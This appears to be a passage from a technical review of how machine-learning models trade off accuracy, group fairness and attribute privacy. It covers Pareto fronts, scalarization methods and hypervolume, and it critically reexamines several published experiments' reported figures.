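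The best values for accuracy, fairness and privacy can come from different models, so a developer can't expect to get them all at once. For CelebA age, the model with 76.3% accuracy may not be the one with the 4.1-point gap or the lowest leak. Picking the best of 121 combinations separately for each goal also favours lucky results, especially on small test sets.

The skin-colour labels are another weakness. The researchers calculated the *individual typology angle* from the colours in each image, then split the images into two groups at a threshold. Lighting and camera settings can change those colours, so an attacker who predicts the label may partly be detecting how the photograph was taken. EyePACS uses the same measure as its protected attribute, even though its images show the retina, not the skin. The fairness gap there may not correspond to a gap between recognizable groups of people.

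These limitations make the effect sizes and correlations poor predictors of what would happen in another system, but they don't undermine the finding that a privacy weight can change fairness in either direction.

### Is face recognition different?

Face recognition was the one task in which fairness and utility clearly conflicted. The true positive rate fell substantially as the fairness weight rose, but only slightly as the privacy weight rose. Paul and colleagues suggest that gender and skin colour help identify people, so removing them also removes information about identity. They add that a slightly different training procedure might explain part of the result. This model added a small trainable network to a frozen face-recognition encoder, and training alternated between that network and the adversaries every seventy batches of images instead of every batch.

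Their explanation is plausible, but an encoder could in principle recognize people without revealing their gender to a stranger. Suppose it could give each person a random code and reproduce that code from every new photograph. It would recognize everyone perfectly, but an attacker who saw an unfamiliar person's code would learn nothing about that person's gender. An attacker who could match the code to a name would learn much more.

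Experiments on other kinds of recognition suggest that encoders can get fairly close to this. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) tested methods for hiding demographic attributes in representations of people's voices, eye movements, typing and walking. With one voice model, accuracy at inferring gender fell from 86.1% to 52.1%, while errors in recognizing speakers barely changed. With another, it fell from 94.8% to 57.0%. In one eye-movement dataset, three of four methods improved both privacy and recognition.

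Hiding gender without harming identification has been harder for faces than for voices. *Enhancing Privacy in Face Analytics Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) describes an earlier method that altered face images to hide gender. The method lowered the accuracy of gender inference only from 91% to 80% on average across three datasets, and it made identification worse. Gender may be more closely tied to identity in faces than in voices, or the methods for faces may have been less effective. The −0.92 correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

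### Later experiments

Later studies have tested parts of the problem. Ekanayake and colleagues measured accuracy, fairness and privacy, but used gender for both fairness and privacy. Others have used separate attributes and measured how changing the treatment of one affects leakage or fairness for another.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) trained networks on face photographs with 12 labelled attributes. They used one attribute as the target and attacked the others to measure leakage. When they used a gradient reversal adversary to hide whichever attribute had leaked most, its leakage fell but leakage of another attribute rose. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

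They also proved that a useful representation must leak something besides the label, provided that no input makes the label certain. If the representation multiplies the chance of guessing the label correctly by some factor, it multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing some attribute by at least as much, even if the attacker already knows the label. That attribute could be any property of the input, so the theorem doesn't imply that hiding race will reveal age. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to check whether hiding one attribute exposes another. If hiding $P$ makes $A$ easier to infer, predictions made from the representation can have a larger demographic parity gap than before.

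Side effects are also common when developers want a model to be fair for two attributes. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets, with four kinds of model and three measures of fairness. Improving fairness for one attribute reduced fairness for the other in 57.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 22.5% to 88.3% depending on the method, and was 64.2% for adversarial debiasing.

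One of the methods changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When it is used to help women, it tends to approve more white women and reject more non-white men, because the original model's predictions for both are often uncertain. This narrows the gap between men and women but widens the gap between white and non-white applicants.

The same study found fewer side effects when the advantaged groups for the two attributes overlapped more. The correlation between overlap and side effects was −0.64, but it is based on only five datasets, in which the attributes were almost unrelated. Correlation between the attributes clearly doesn't fully explain the side effects. Two of the datasets came from successive versions of the same health survey and had nearly identical correlations between race and sex, but when the methods targeted sex, fairness for race worsened in 74.2%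 of cases in one and 48.5% in the other.

Improving fairness for one attribute can have only a modest effect on fairness for another. In a smile-detection experiment, *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) reports that reducing gender bias cut the parity gap for gender by 0.189 and raised the gap for age by 0.033. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that five methods worsened fairness for the other attribute by no more than 5%. These results are consistent with Paul and colleagues' claim that the effect on a second attribute depends on the method and the data, but they cover only fairness, not how well either attribute is hidden.

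Askari and Golnari (2026) tested hiding attributes more directly in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from representations of chest X-rays. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the model classified sick patients as healthy. But because they erased all three attributes at once, the result doesn't show whether hiding race alone would have made the diagnoses fairer across ages.

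## Why can no single weighting be best on all three?

Training with different weights gives a developer a set of models, and usually no single model has the fewest errors, the smallest parity gap and the smallest leak. Suppose the private attribute is again the protected one ($P=A$), and a developer has three candidates:

| Model | Error rate | Parity gap | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
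| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Protective | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compromise | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Lower is better in every column. Many developers would want the compromise, but no weighted sum of the three numbers will ever select it.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Write $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$ for a model's three numbers. Model $m'$ *dominates* model $m$ if

$$\ell_i(m')\le\ell_i(m)\ \text{for every } i,\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_j(m')<\ell_j(m)\ \text{for at least one } j.$$

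A model is *Pareto-optimal* if no available model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. The three candidates are all on the front. A fourth model with the numbers (0.17, 0.13, 0.20) would not be, because the compromise has the same parity gap but makes fewer errors and leaks less. The developer can discard the fourth model without deciding how much each goal matters, but must decide this to choose among the other three.

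A model can be Pareto-optimal without being good. If the only input to the lender's encoder is whether each applicant will repay, every representation that leaks nothing about the private attribute is useless for predicting repayment. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone is then Pareto-optimal, because no more accurate model is equally private.

### What a weighted sum selects

A weighted sum scores each model by

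$$S=w_1\ell_1+w_2\ell_2+w_3\ell_3.$$

If all the weights are positive, the model with the lowest score is Pareto-optimal, since any model that dominated it would have a lower score. This can fail if a weight is zero. With no weight on privacy, for example, an encoder that outputs only its decision gets the same score as one that also outputs the person's group.

Apart from ties, each set of weights selects one model. The weights set how much of one goal the developer will give up for another. If the error rate has a weight of 4 and the other two numbers have a weight of 1, the developer will accept up to 10 more wrong decisions per 1,000 people to reduce the attacker's advantage by 0.04, and no calculation can show whether that trade-off is right.

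| Weights on error, gap and advantage | Accurate | Protective | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.47 |
| 4, 1, 1 | **0.90** | **0.90** | 0.95 |
| 10, 1, 1 | **1.50** | 2.10 | 1.91 |

No choice of weights selects the compromise. The point halfway between the accurate and protective models, (0.15, 0.125, 0.175), is better than the compromise on every measure, so its weighted sum is always lower. That sum is the average of the two models' sums, so at least one of them must also have a lower sum than the compromise. Geometrically, minimizing a weighted sum finds the models that a flat surface touches first as it moves towards the front, and the surface can't touch a model that sits in a dent.

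Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that most methods for making a model fairer during training minimize its error plus a multiple of its unfairness, so they can miss compromises that lie in the dents. PFA can miss them too, even though it adjusts its weights automatically, because it still minimizes a weighted sum at each step. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), weighted sums remain the dominant approach in deep learning. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and select from a population of models, can find models in the dents but scale poorly to large networks.

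### Minimizing the worst shortfall

*Chebyshev scalarization* can select the compromise. It starts from the *ideal point* $z^*$, which combines the best value of each goal, here (0.10, 0.05, 0.05). No candidate achieves all three values. The method then selects the model whose largest weighted distance from the ideal is smallest:

$$\min_m\ \max_i\ w_i\left(\ell_i(m)-z_i^*\right).$$

A natural choice of weights divides each distance by the range of that number among the candidates, so 0 is the best value and 1 the worst:

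| Model | Error | Parity gap | Advantage | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 | **0.60** |

Choosing the weights is still a value judgement. If the developer skips this scaling and gives the parity gap and the advantage a weight of 1 each, the method selects the protective model when the weight on error is below 1.3, the compromise when it is between 1.3 and about 4.2, and the accurate model when it is higher.

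Each Pareto-optimal model can be selected with some choice of weights, but the method can also return a dominated model. For example, a model with values (0.16, 0.14, 0.18) has a largest scaled distance of 0.60, the same as the compromise, although its parity gap is larger. Adding a small weighted sum to the score breaks such ties.

Wei and Niethammer tested Chebyshev scalarization on income and reoffending data, with 15 weights and 100 random splits of each dataset, and compared it with a form of adversarial debiasing. Out of 1,500 models per method, the better version of Chebyshev scalarization produced 44, 33 and 89 undominated models in three tests, while the adversarial method produced 13, 9 and 27.

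These counts are weak evidence for Chebyshev scalarization. They compare each model only with others from the same method, so a method that found one excellent model and 1,499 worse ones would score 1. The two methods also used different measures of unfairness in training, and the test used a measure close to the one that Wei and Niethammer's method minimized. A fair test would change only the way of combining the losses. The researchers also report that many weights gave nearly identical models and that many models were dominated, probably because training never finds the exact optimum.

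*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several goals, compares methods more directly. A smoothed version of the Chebyshev score was the most robust method when the front had deep dents, but it has to estimate the ideal point during training. The benchmark doesn't cover fairness or attribute privacy.

### Choosing between two models at random

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes randomization as a remedy. If the developer tosses a coin for each person to choose between the accurate and the protective model, the expected error rate is 0.15, the parity gap is at most 0.125, and an attacker who sees one representation per person has an advantage of at most 0.175. The coin toss therefore dominates the compromise. If the developer may randomize between models in any proportion, the front is convex, and every point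 on it minimizes some weighted sum.

Weights of 4, 1 and 1 don't determine which model to use, because the accurate model, the protective model and every lottery between them get the same score. The developer has to choose the odds of using each model separately.

Randomization is also risky for privacy. If the service tosses a new coin for every request, an attacker who collects five representations of the same person has a 97% chance of getting at least one from the accurate model, which leaks more. Having representations from both models could help the attacker further, as Tian and colleagues found for fair models and their originals. The service can toss the coin once per person and keep the result, but then half of the people always have the less private representation. Two identical applicants can also get different decisions. A developer who finds this unacceptable has good reason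 to prefer the compromise, even though randomization is better on average.

### Limits on unfairness and leakage

Developers can also minimize the error rate subject to limits on the other two goals:

$$\min_m\ \ell_1(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_2(m)\le\gamma,\quad \ell_3(m)\le\varepsilon.$$

If the parity gap can be at most 0.15 and the attacker's advantage at most 0.20, the accurate model does not qualify, and the compromise makes the fewest errors among the rest. Any model on the Pareto front can be selected by setting the limits to its own parity gap and attacker's advantage. A more accurate model that met those limits would dominate it, which is impossible because no model dominates a Pareto-optimal one.

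Limits are easier to explain to a regulator than weights, but a small change in a limit can have a large effect. Lowering the limit on the advantage from 0.18 to 0.17 rules out the compromise and raises the error rate from 16% to 20%. A regulator who sees only the selected model wouldn't know that.

Enforcing a limit on leakage also requires measuring it, and an experimental attack gives only a lower bound. Zamani and colleagues instead limit the mutual information $I(Z;A)$ and maximize what the representation reveals about the task. By Pinsker's inequality, a limit of 0.0162 nats guarantees an advantage of at most 0.18 when the two groups are equally large. But the guarantee holds only if the developer can calculate $I(Z;A)$ or bound it from above.

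### Steps that improve every goal

Gradient methods change the training process instead of the score. The *gradient* of a loss, $g_i$, shows how quickly the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* looks for a step that reduces all the losses at once. At each step it solves

$$\min_w\left\|\sum_i w_i g_i\right\|^2,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

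and moves the parameters against the resulting combination of gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two losses, with gradients $g_1=(3,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Training on the unweighted sum moves the parameters against $(2,1)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, this lowers the first loss by $6\eta$ but raises the second by $\eta$. The algorithm uses weights of 5/17 and 12/17 and moves against $(3/17,12/17)$, which lowers both losses by $9\eta/17$. If the combination it finds is zero, no small step lowers every loss, and training stops.

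The algorithm may stop at a point that is not on the front, because a larger change might still improve every goal. If it stops on the front, the starting point and the path of training, rather than explicit weights, determine which compromise between the goals the developer gets.

In *Multi-objective Privacy-preserving Text Representation Learning*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this method to accuracy and attribute privacy. They trained networks on online reviews to label each word's part of speech while hiding the reviewer's age and gender. Their privacy score is 1 minus the attacker's F-score, which combines the share of positive cases the attacker finds with the share of its positive guesses that are right.

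| Training | Accuracy | Privacy score for age | Privacy score for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Privacy only | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Weighted sum, weights from a grid search | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The gradient method did better than the weighted sum in every column, but the privacy scores are hard to trust. A score of 0.83 means the attacker's F-score was 0.17. Under the usual definition of F-score, an attacker who always answers "yes" would score higher than that unless fewer than about 9% of authors have the attribute. The privacy loss may also be the wrong objective, because it rewards the model for making the opposite of the true attribute predictable, and an attacker can reverse the answer. The experiment therefore shows how to use the method for privacy, but not how well the method hides an attribute.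 It didn't measure group fairness.

*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to let developers choose their compromise between the two. The developer specifies a ratio between the fairness and accuracy losses. The method first trains on whichever loss is too high for that ratio, then looks for steps that reduce both losses while staying close to the ratio. It averages gradients over time, because a small batch may contain nobody from some groups, and ignores the gradients of parameters with small values, which are mostly noise.

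Du and colleagues compared six settings of their method with six weighted sums. They measured unfairness as the sum of the groups' differences from the overall true and false positive rates. In hate speech detection, five of the weighted sums gave about 74% to 75% accuracy with unfairness of 5.1 to 7.4 points. The sixth, which put the most weight on fairness, gave a nearly random classifier with 51% accuracy and unfairness of 0.1 points. Their method produced models in between, such as one with 72.1% accuracy and unfairness of 3.5 points. Theory predicts this kind of gap for weighted sums, although a finer grid of weights might have filled it.

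In predicting occupations from biographies, their method had a *hypervolume* (a single score for a set of models) of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the weighted sums. Yet one weighted-sum model, with 90.6% accuracy and unfairness of 7.4, was more accurate and fairer than four of their six models. Their method reached lower levels of unfairness, but its accuracy fell to 76% at the lowest level.

### One model with adjustable preferences

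Training a separate model for every preference is slow. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train two sets of network parameters together, $\omega_1$ for accuracy and $\omega_2$ for fairness. For each batch of data they draw a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, mix the two sets, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}\quad\text{with parameters}\quad(1-\alpha)\,\omega_1+\alpha\,\omega_2.$$

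After training, a user can choose any $\alpha$ without training again. On census data and celebrity photographs, the resulting curve of accuracy against demographic parity mostly matched that of 20 separately trained models. Training took 36% longer than for one ordinary model on average and needed twice the memory. On one employment dataset, their timing table gives 4.25 seconds for the adjustable model and 3.53 for an ordinary one, so 100 ordinary models would take about 353 seconds. (The abstract swaps the two figures.)

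*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) uses a single network that takes the fairness weight as an extra input. If the network is large enough, it can in theory do as well as a separate model for each weight.

Both methods reduce the computation needed to explore the front, but they still minimize a weighted sum at each setting, so they can miss the same compromises. They can also weaken privacy, because the safest setting no longer protects a person if an attacker can obtain that person's representation at several settings.

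### Do the alternatives beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Most of the evidence comes from *multi-task learning*, in which one network learns several prediction tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard techniques against overfitting, matched or beat more complex methods. It suggested that the complex methods work partly by preventing overfitting.

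Hu and colleagues replied with a theoretical study of networks that have no nonlinear layers and are too small to do every task as well as possible. For a network with a single hidden unit, they proved, under mild assumptions, that weighted sums reach the whole front only if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can make them all agree in direction. This is always possible with two tasks but not always with three. They then trained 100,000 such networks with random task weights to predict three torques from robot data. The results clustered where one or two tasks did well, while two gradient methods found balanced solutions that the weighted sums had missed.

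Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tested larger nonlinear networks. The table shows average performance relative to training a separate network for each task:

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
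| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did badly when the tasks' gradients pointed in different directions, but good fixed weights nearly closed the gap. Gama and Grassi took those weights from runs of the specialized methods, so finding them required running those methods first. The weights could also give unstable results, with one set ranging from about −50% to −95% on the molecules. *AutoScale* (2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that weighted sums often match or beat the alternatives in large experiments, but that finding good weights efficiently remains an unsolved problem.

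A developer should therefore compare any new method with a carefully tuned weighted sum, not with equal weights. But average performance across tasks doesn't show whether a method can find a particular compromise. No model in these experiments was trained for accuracy, group fairness and attribute privacy together, so the claim that specialized methods do better on all three is still untested.

### Impartiality among the goals

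In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to letting engineers settle these questions while tuning a model. Engineers usually optimize accuracy and treat fairness and privacy as settings, so a social choice is presented as a technical one. Under the paper's principle of *impartiality*, a training method shouldn't favour one goal over another, but should produce the whole Pareto front, from which regulators, elected officials or the public can choose.

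In an example from Yaghini and colleagues' conference slides, a private company builds a chest X-ray model for regional hospitals, and regulators have to specify acceptable levels of unfairness and privacy. If they set these limits in advance, they see only part of the front and may miss a much better model just beyond a limit.

Privacy here means differential privacy, which protects individual records but not attributes. Yaghini and colleagues measure fairness by demographic parity and propose two methods:

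- *FairDP-SGD* limits the influence of each training example on the model's gradient and adds random noise, as ordinary differentially private training does. It also adds a weighted penalty for the parity gap, which it measures on public data so that the measurement uses up none of the privacy protection.
- *FairPATE* divides the private data among many "teacher" models. They vote on labels for public data, with noise added to the votes, and a "student" model learns from these labels. FairPATE rejects a label if the teachers disagree too much or if accepting it would make the parity gap too large.

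The stage at which a developer enforces fairness affects privacy. If the developer first removes examples to balance the private training data, one person's record can affect which other records remain. Yaghini and colleagues prove that, with two groups and a permitted parity gap of 0.05, this can weaken the privacy guarantee from $\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. If the developer instead checks fairness after the teacher models have voted, part of the privacy budget is used on labels that the student model never trains on. FairPATE avoids both problems by checking fairness during the vote.

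Both methods can also refuse to make a prediction when it would push the parity gap over the limit. This adds a fourth goal, the share of people who get an answer. On a set of face images, with a parity gap of 0.01, the results were:

| Method | Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (lower is better) | Accuracy when it answers | People who get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | 8.65 | 83.8% | 78% |
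| FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 81.2% | 72% |
| Private labels, then a fairness filter | 10.0 | 82.6% | 82% |
| Private labels, then a fairness penalty | 10.0 | 81.4% | 74% |

FairPATE dominates only the method in the last row of the table. FairDP-SGD has a stronger privacy guarantee than FairPATE, and the fairness filter leaves fewer people without an answer. On a dataset of coloured digits, with $\varepsilon=1$, FairDP-SGD was 88.8% accurate and FairPATE 73.8%. The abstract of *Learning to Walk Impartially on the Pareto Frontier* (2023), the conference version, claims significantly better trade-offs than methods that optimize one goal and tune the rest, but this table only partly supports that claim.

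Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. The perfect lender could equalize its approval rates by refusing to decide on 100 repayers in group 0 and 100 defaulters in group 1. It would still be 100% accurate for everyone else, but a fifth of its applicants would get no decision. The filter also has to use each person's group, which is awkward if the aim is to hide it.

The case for showing decision-makers the whole front applies equally to attribute privacy, with the attacker's advantage in place of $\varepsilon$. But the guarantees of FairDP-SGD and FairPATE don't carry over, because differential privacy follows from how a method works, whereas a developer usually has to estimate the attacker's advantage by experiment. Impartiality doesn't remove value judgements either, since someone still has to choose demographic parity over equalised odds and then choose a point on the front.

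Yaghini and colleagues suggest that regulators without access to private data could use the front from a similar public dataset. Two face-image datasets gave fronts of similar shape when the task was predicting gender and the protected attribute was race, but other datasets gave different shapes. For attribute privacy, relying on the public dataset would be risky if its base rates differed from those of the private data.

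### When one model is best on all three

If the goals don't conflict, the front is a single point, and every set of positive weights selects it. Hu and colleagues show that this happens in multi-task learning when a network is large enough to do every task as well as possible at the same time.

A larger network doesn't remove a conflict that comes from the data, such as the difference in base rates between the lender's groups. But if base rates are equal and the input determines the label, an encoder that outputs only the correct prediction is best on all three goals.

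The choice of weights matters little when the conflict is small. Suppose 51% of one group and 49% of the other repay, and the encoder knows each applicant's group and whether they will repay. Perfect prediction then gives a parity gap and an attacker's advantage of 0.02 each, and eliminating both requires only 10 wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants.

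## How should results on all three be reported?

A developer who trains with many different weights ends up with many models and three numbers for each. Researchers usually condense these into a table of best values, a set of correlations, a combined score or a plot of the Pareto front. The three candidates from the previous section are enough to show how each format can mislead. The table adds a fourth model, from a training run that failed:

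| Model | Error rate | Parity gap | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Protective | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise | 16% | 13 | 18 |
| Failed run | 50% | 20 | 30 |

Nobody would use the failed run, because the accurate model dominates it, so it should not affect how the other models compare.

### Best values and correlations

A table of only the best values would list a 10% error rate, a 5-point parity gap and a 5-point attacker advantage, even though no single model achieves all three. The table should instead show all three results for each model that is best on one measure.

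Across the three useful models, the correlation between error rate and parity gap is −0.99, which looks like a severe trade-off. Including the failed run changes it to +0.30, as if accuracy and fairness improved together, even though the developer's options are the same. Leaving out dominated models doesn't solve this, because with two goals, a more accurate model on the front always has a larger gap. The correlation is then negative no matter how little improving fairness reduces accuracy.

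### A combined score that depends on the other models

Paul and colleagues, who used one adversary for fairness and another for privacy, also ranked their models by a combined score, *Conjunctive Soft Ranking* (CSR). It first rescales each measure $M$ so that the lowest value among the trained models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$N(M)=\frac{M-M_{\min}}{M_{\max}-M_{\min}}.$$

Then it takes a weighted average, reversing the two measures for which lower is better:

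$$\mathrm{CSR}=100\left[\gamma_U N(M_U)+\gamma_A\big(1-N(M_A)\big)+\gamma_P\big(1-N(M_P)\big)\right].$$

Here $M_U$ is accuracy or the true positive rate, $M_A$ is the gap between groups, and $M_P$ is the attacker's balanced accuracy. (Using the attacker's advantage instead gives the same score.) The weights $\gamma$ add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.2 on each of the others, the scores are:

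| Model | Score without the failed run | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | **60** | 60 |
| Protective | 40 | **85** |
| Compromise | 43 | 70 |
| Failed run | not included | 0 |

The failed run moves the accurate model from first place to third. It widens the range of accuracies from 10 points to 40, so the protective model's 10-point disadvantage in accuracy lowers its score by 15 points instead of 60.

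For the same reason, CSR scores from different experiments aren't comparable. Paul and colleagues' top scores were around 75 to 78 for face recognition and 76 to 92 for retinal photographs, but this doesn't mean the retinal models were better.

The score can also hide a good result. For the retinal photographs, the top score was 76 with most weight on utility, and 92 with most weight on either fairness or privacy. If one model earned all three scores, it must have been both the fairest and the most private, with utility 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Readers have to calculate this themselves because the paper doesn't print the model's three values together.

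### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* scores a whole set of models. It requires a *reference point* $r$ that is worse than the models on every measure. Each model dominates a box that stretches from its own values to the reference point, and the hypervolume is the volume that all the boxes cover, counting overlaps once:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S,r)=\mathrm{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{m\in S}\,[\ell_1(m),r_1]\times[\ell_2(m),r_2]\times[\ell_3(m),r_3]\Big).$$

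Suppose one training method produces the accurate and protective models, and another produces only the compromise. With a reference point at an error rate of 30%, a parity gap of 35 points and an advantage of 55 points, the accurate model's box has a volume of $20\times15\times25=7{,}500$ and the protective model's has a volume of $10\times30\times50=15{,}000$. The two boxes overlap in a volume of $10\times15\times25=3{,}750$, so the first method's hypervolume is 18,750. This is larger than the second method's hypervolume of $14\times22\times37=11{,}396$.

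The reference point in this example lies beyond the worst value of each measure by the full range of that measure. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests this choice for users who care about the extremes of the front. A more usual rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows, goes beyond the worst value by only a tenth of the range. The winner then changes:

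| Reference point (error, gap, advantage) | Accurate and protective | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 35, 55 | **18,750** | 11,396 |
| 21, 21.5, 32.5 | 491 | **616** |

Hypervolume is still useful when one front dominates another, because the dominating front always has the larger hypervolume (*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, 2025). When the fronts cross, the choice of reference point matters. *FairRF* (2026), a study of fairness methods, sets its reference point by adding 0.5 to the worst values among all the fronts it compares, so including one more bad method can change every score. A paper that uses hypervolume should publish its reference point and each model's values so that readers can recompute the scores with a different reference point.

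### An automated search for the front

Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023), in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness*, used hypervolume to guide a search for good models. Their system, PFairDP, varies how strongly it removes group differences from the training data, how much noise it adds during training, and ordinary settings such as the learning rate. After training each model, it fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the settings with the largest expected gain in hypervolume.

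They tested it on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on MEPS, a US survey of medical care, with race. PFairDP started from 16 random settings and chose 250 more. On both datasets it found fronts with larger hypervolumes than a grid of 256 settings or 300 random ones, and it was already ahead after about 100 models. These are two of the choices it found for each dataset:

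| Data | Accuracy | Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (lower is better) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.75% | 0.390 | 5.15 points |
| Adult | 80.50% | 0.065 | 5.52 |
| MEPS | 84.46% | 0.442 | 1.61 |
| MEPS | 84.72% | 0.255 | 1.78 |

On the Adult dataset, a developer can reduce $\varepsilon$ to a sixth of its original value by giving up a quarter of a point of accuracy and 0.4 points of fairness.

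The hypervolumes are hard to interpret. The reference point has an accuracy of 0, a parity gap of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, but Ficiu and colleagues transform the measures before computing the volume. An accuracy of $a$ becomes $\log a-\log(1-a)$, which is minus infinity at $a=0$, and a parity gap of 1 also becomes infinite. With this exact reference point, every front would have infinite hypervolume. The program presumably uses values slightly inside those limits, and the reported volumes depend on the values chosen.

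Privacy in PFairDP means differential privacy, so these fronts don't show whether an attacker could infer anyone's sex or race. A developer could replace $\varepsilon$ with the attacker's advantage, but the search would then select settings on which the attack happened to fail. The developer would need to retest the chosen models with new attackers.

Three-dimensional fronts are hard to read on a page, so Ficiu and colleagues left theirs out of the main paper and provided interactive plots instead. Plots of two goals at a time are easier to read but can make a good model look bad. For example, a model with an error rate of 17%, a parity gap of 14 points and an advantage of 6 looks worse than the compromise on a plot of error against parity gap, although it leaks only a third as much. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) also presents a whole front of accuracy, fairness and differential privacy to the people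 who must choose.

### Reading PFA's results

Ekanayake and colleagues compared PFA, their adversarially trained system, with four other methods on five datasets. Gender was both the protected and the private attribute. These are the results for COMPAS:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60.9% | 6.9 points | 80.4% |
| Laplace noise | 61.0% | 9.8 | 80.3% |
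| PFairDP | 79.0% | 12.0 | 88.0% |
| FairDP | 65.5% | 13.1 | 68.2% |
| PFA | 67.1% | 3.6 | 54.8% |

In the COMPAS data, 80.9% of the records are male, so an attacker who always guesses "male" is right about 81% of the time. The attacks on the two noise methods came within a point of this accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, as we would expect if the attacker guessed "male" for almost everyone. If so, those methods may not leak gender at all. Ekanayake and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal attacker accuracy, which makes PFA seem to hide gender far better than added noise does.

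The answer depends on whether the figures are balanced accuracies. The paper describes the attacker's success as prediction accuracy "or related metrics" and doesn't say that it is balanced. The two readings imply very different leaks:

| Attack result | Advantage if balanced | Advantage if not balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 80.4% | 0.61 | anywhere from 0 to 0.76 |
| PFA, 54.8% | 0.10 | anywhere from 0 to 0.44 |

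The last column is calculated from the share of men in the data, 0.809. Plain accuracy is 0.809 times the fraction of men the attacker identifies correctly, plus 0.191 times the fraction of women. An attacker with 54.8% accuracy could be identifying every woman and 44% of the men, which gives an advantage of 0.44, or guessing at random. If the figures are plain accuracies, readers can't tell from them which method leaks more.

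The results on Adult also suggest that the attacker was scored by plain accuracy. About two-thirds of the people in that dataset are men, and the attacker's accuracy against PFA was 67.2%, which is about what always guessing "male" would achieve. Ekanayake and colleagues describe this as 17.2 points above random.

On that reading, the 54.8% for COMPAS is 26 points below a constant guess. An attacker trained to be accurate should rarely do so badly, so either the attack failed or this result comes from data with a different mix of men and women. The paper's discussion mentions a balanced version of COMPAS. If PFA's row used it and the noise rows didn't, the rows aren't comparable.

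Attacks that do worse than a constant guess are not rare. Jayaraman and Evans tested four attribute inference attacks on two attributes in each of two datasets. In three of these four cases, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of the attacks. Only the fourth attack beat it in all four. For race in census records, the constant guess was right 78% of the time, the three weaker attacks 65%, 6% and 6%, and the fourth 83%.

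### How PFA's authors chose the runs

For each method, the table averages the five runs that passed the selection rule described earlier, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 65% where possible. If this isn't balanced accuracy, a model that leaks nothing fails the limit on COMPAS, because the attacker can still score 81% by always guessing "male". The rule would then favour runs in which the attack malfunctioned, which might explain the 54.8%.

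Picking the most accurate runs also exaggerates accuracy if the same test data are used both to pick the runs and to report their accuracy. For example, if 50 models are all truly 75% accurate, and their measured accuracies vary independently by chance on a test of 200 people, the best five will average about 80% on that test. The methods also had different numbers of configurations to pick from, with 50 for PFA and PFairDP and 80 for each noise method.

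The "±" figures in the table describe the spread among five selected configurations, so they don't show how much one configuration varies between random seeds. The table gives PFairDP's accuracy on Adult as 83% ± 20%, and the 20% is almost certainly a mistake. Five configurations can have that mean and spread only if at least one is over 90% accurate, but ordinary models reach about 85% on these data.

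### What one fairness criterion leaves out

On MEPS, PFA's parity gap was 12.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the labels. Its predictions differed more between men and women than the true outcomes did, even though training penalized this difference. The same model looks almost perfectly fair when measured by equal opportunity, with a gap of 1.1 points.

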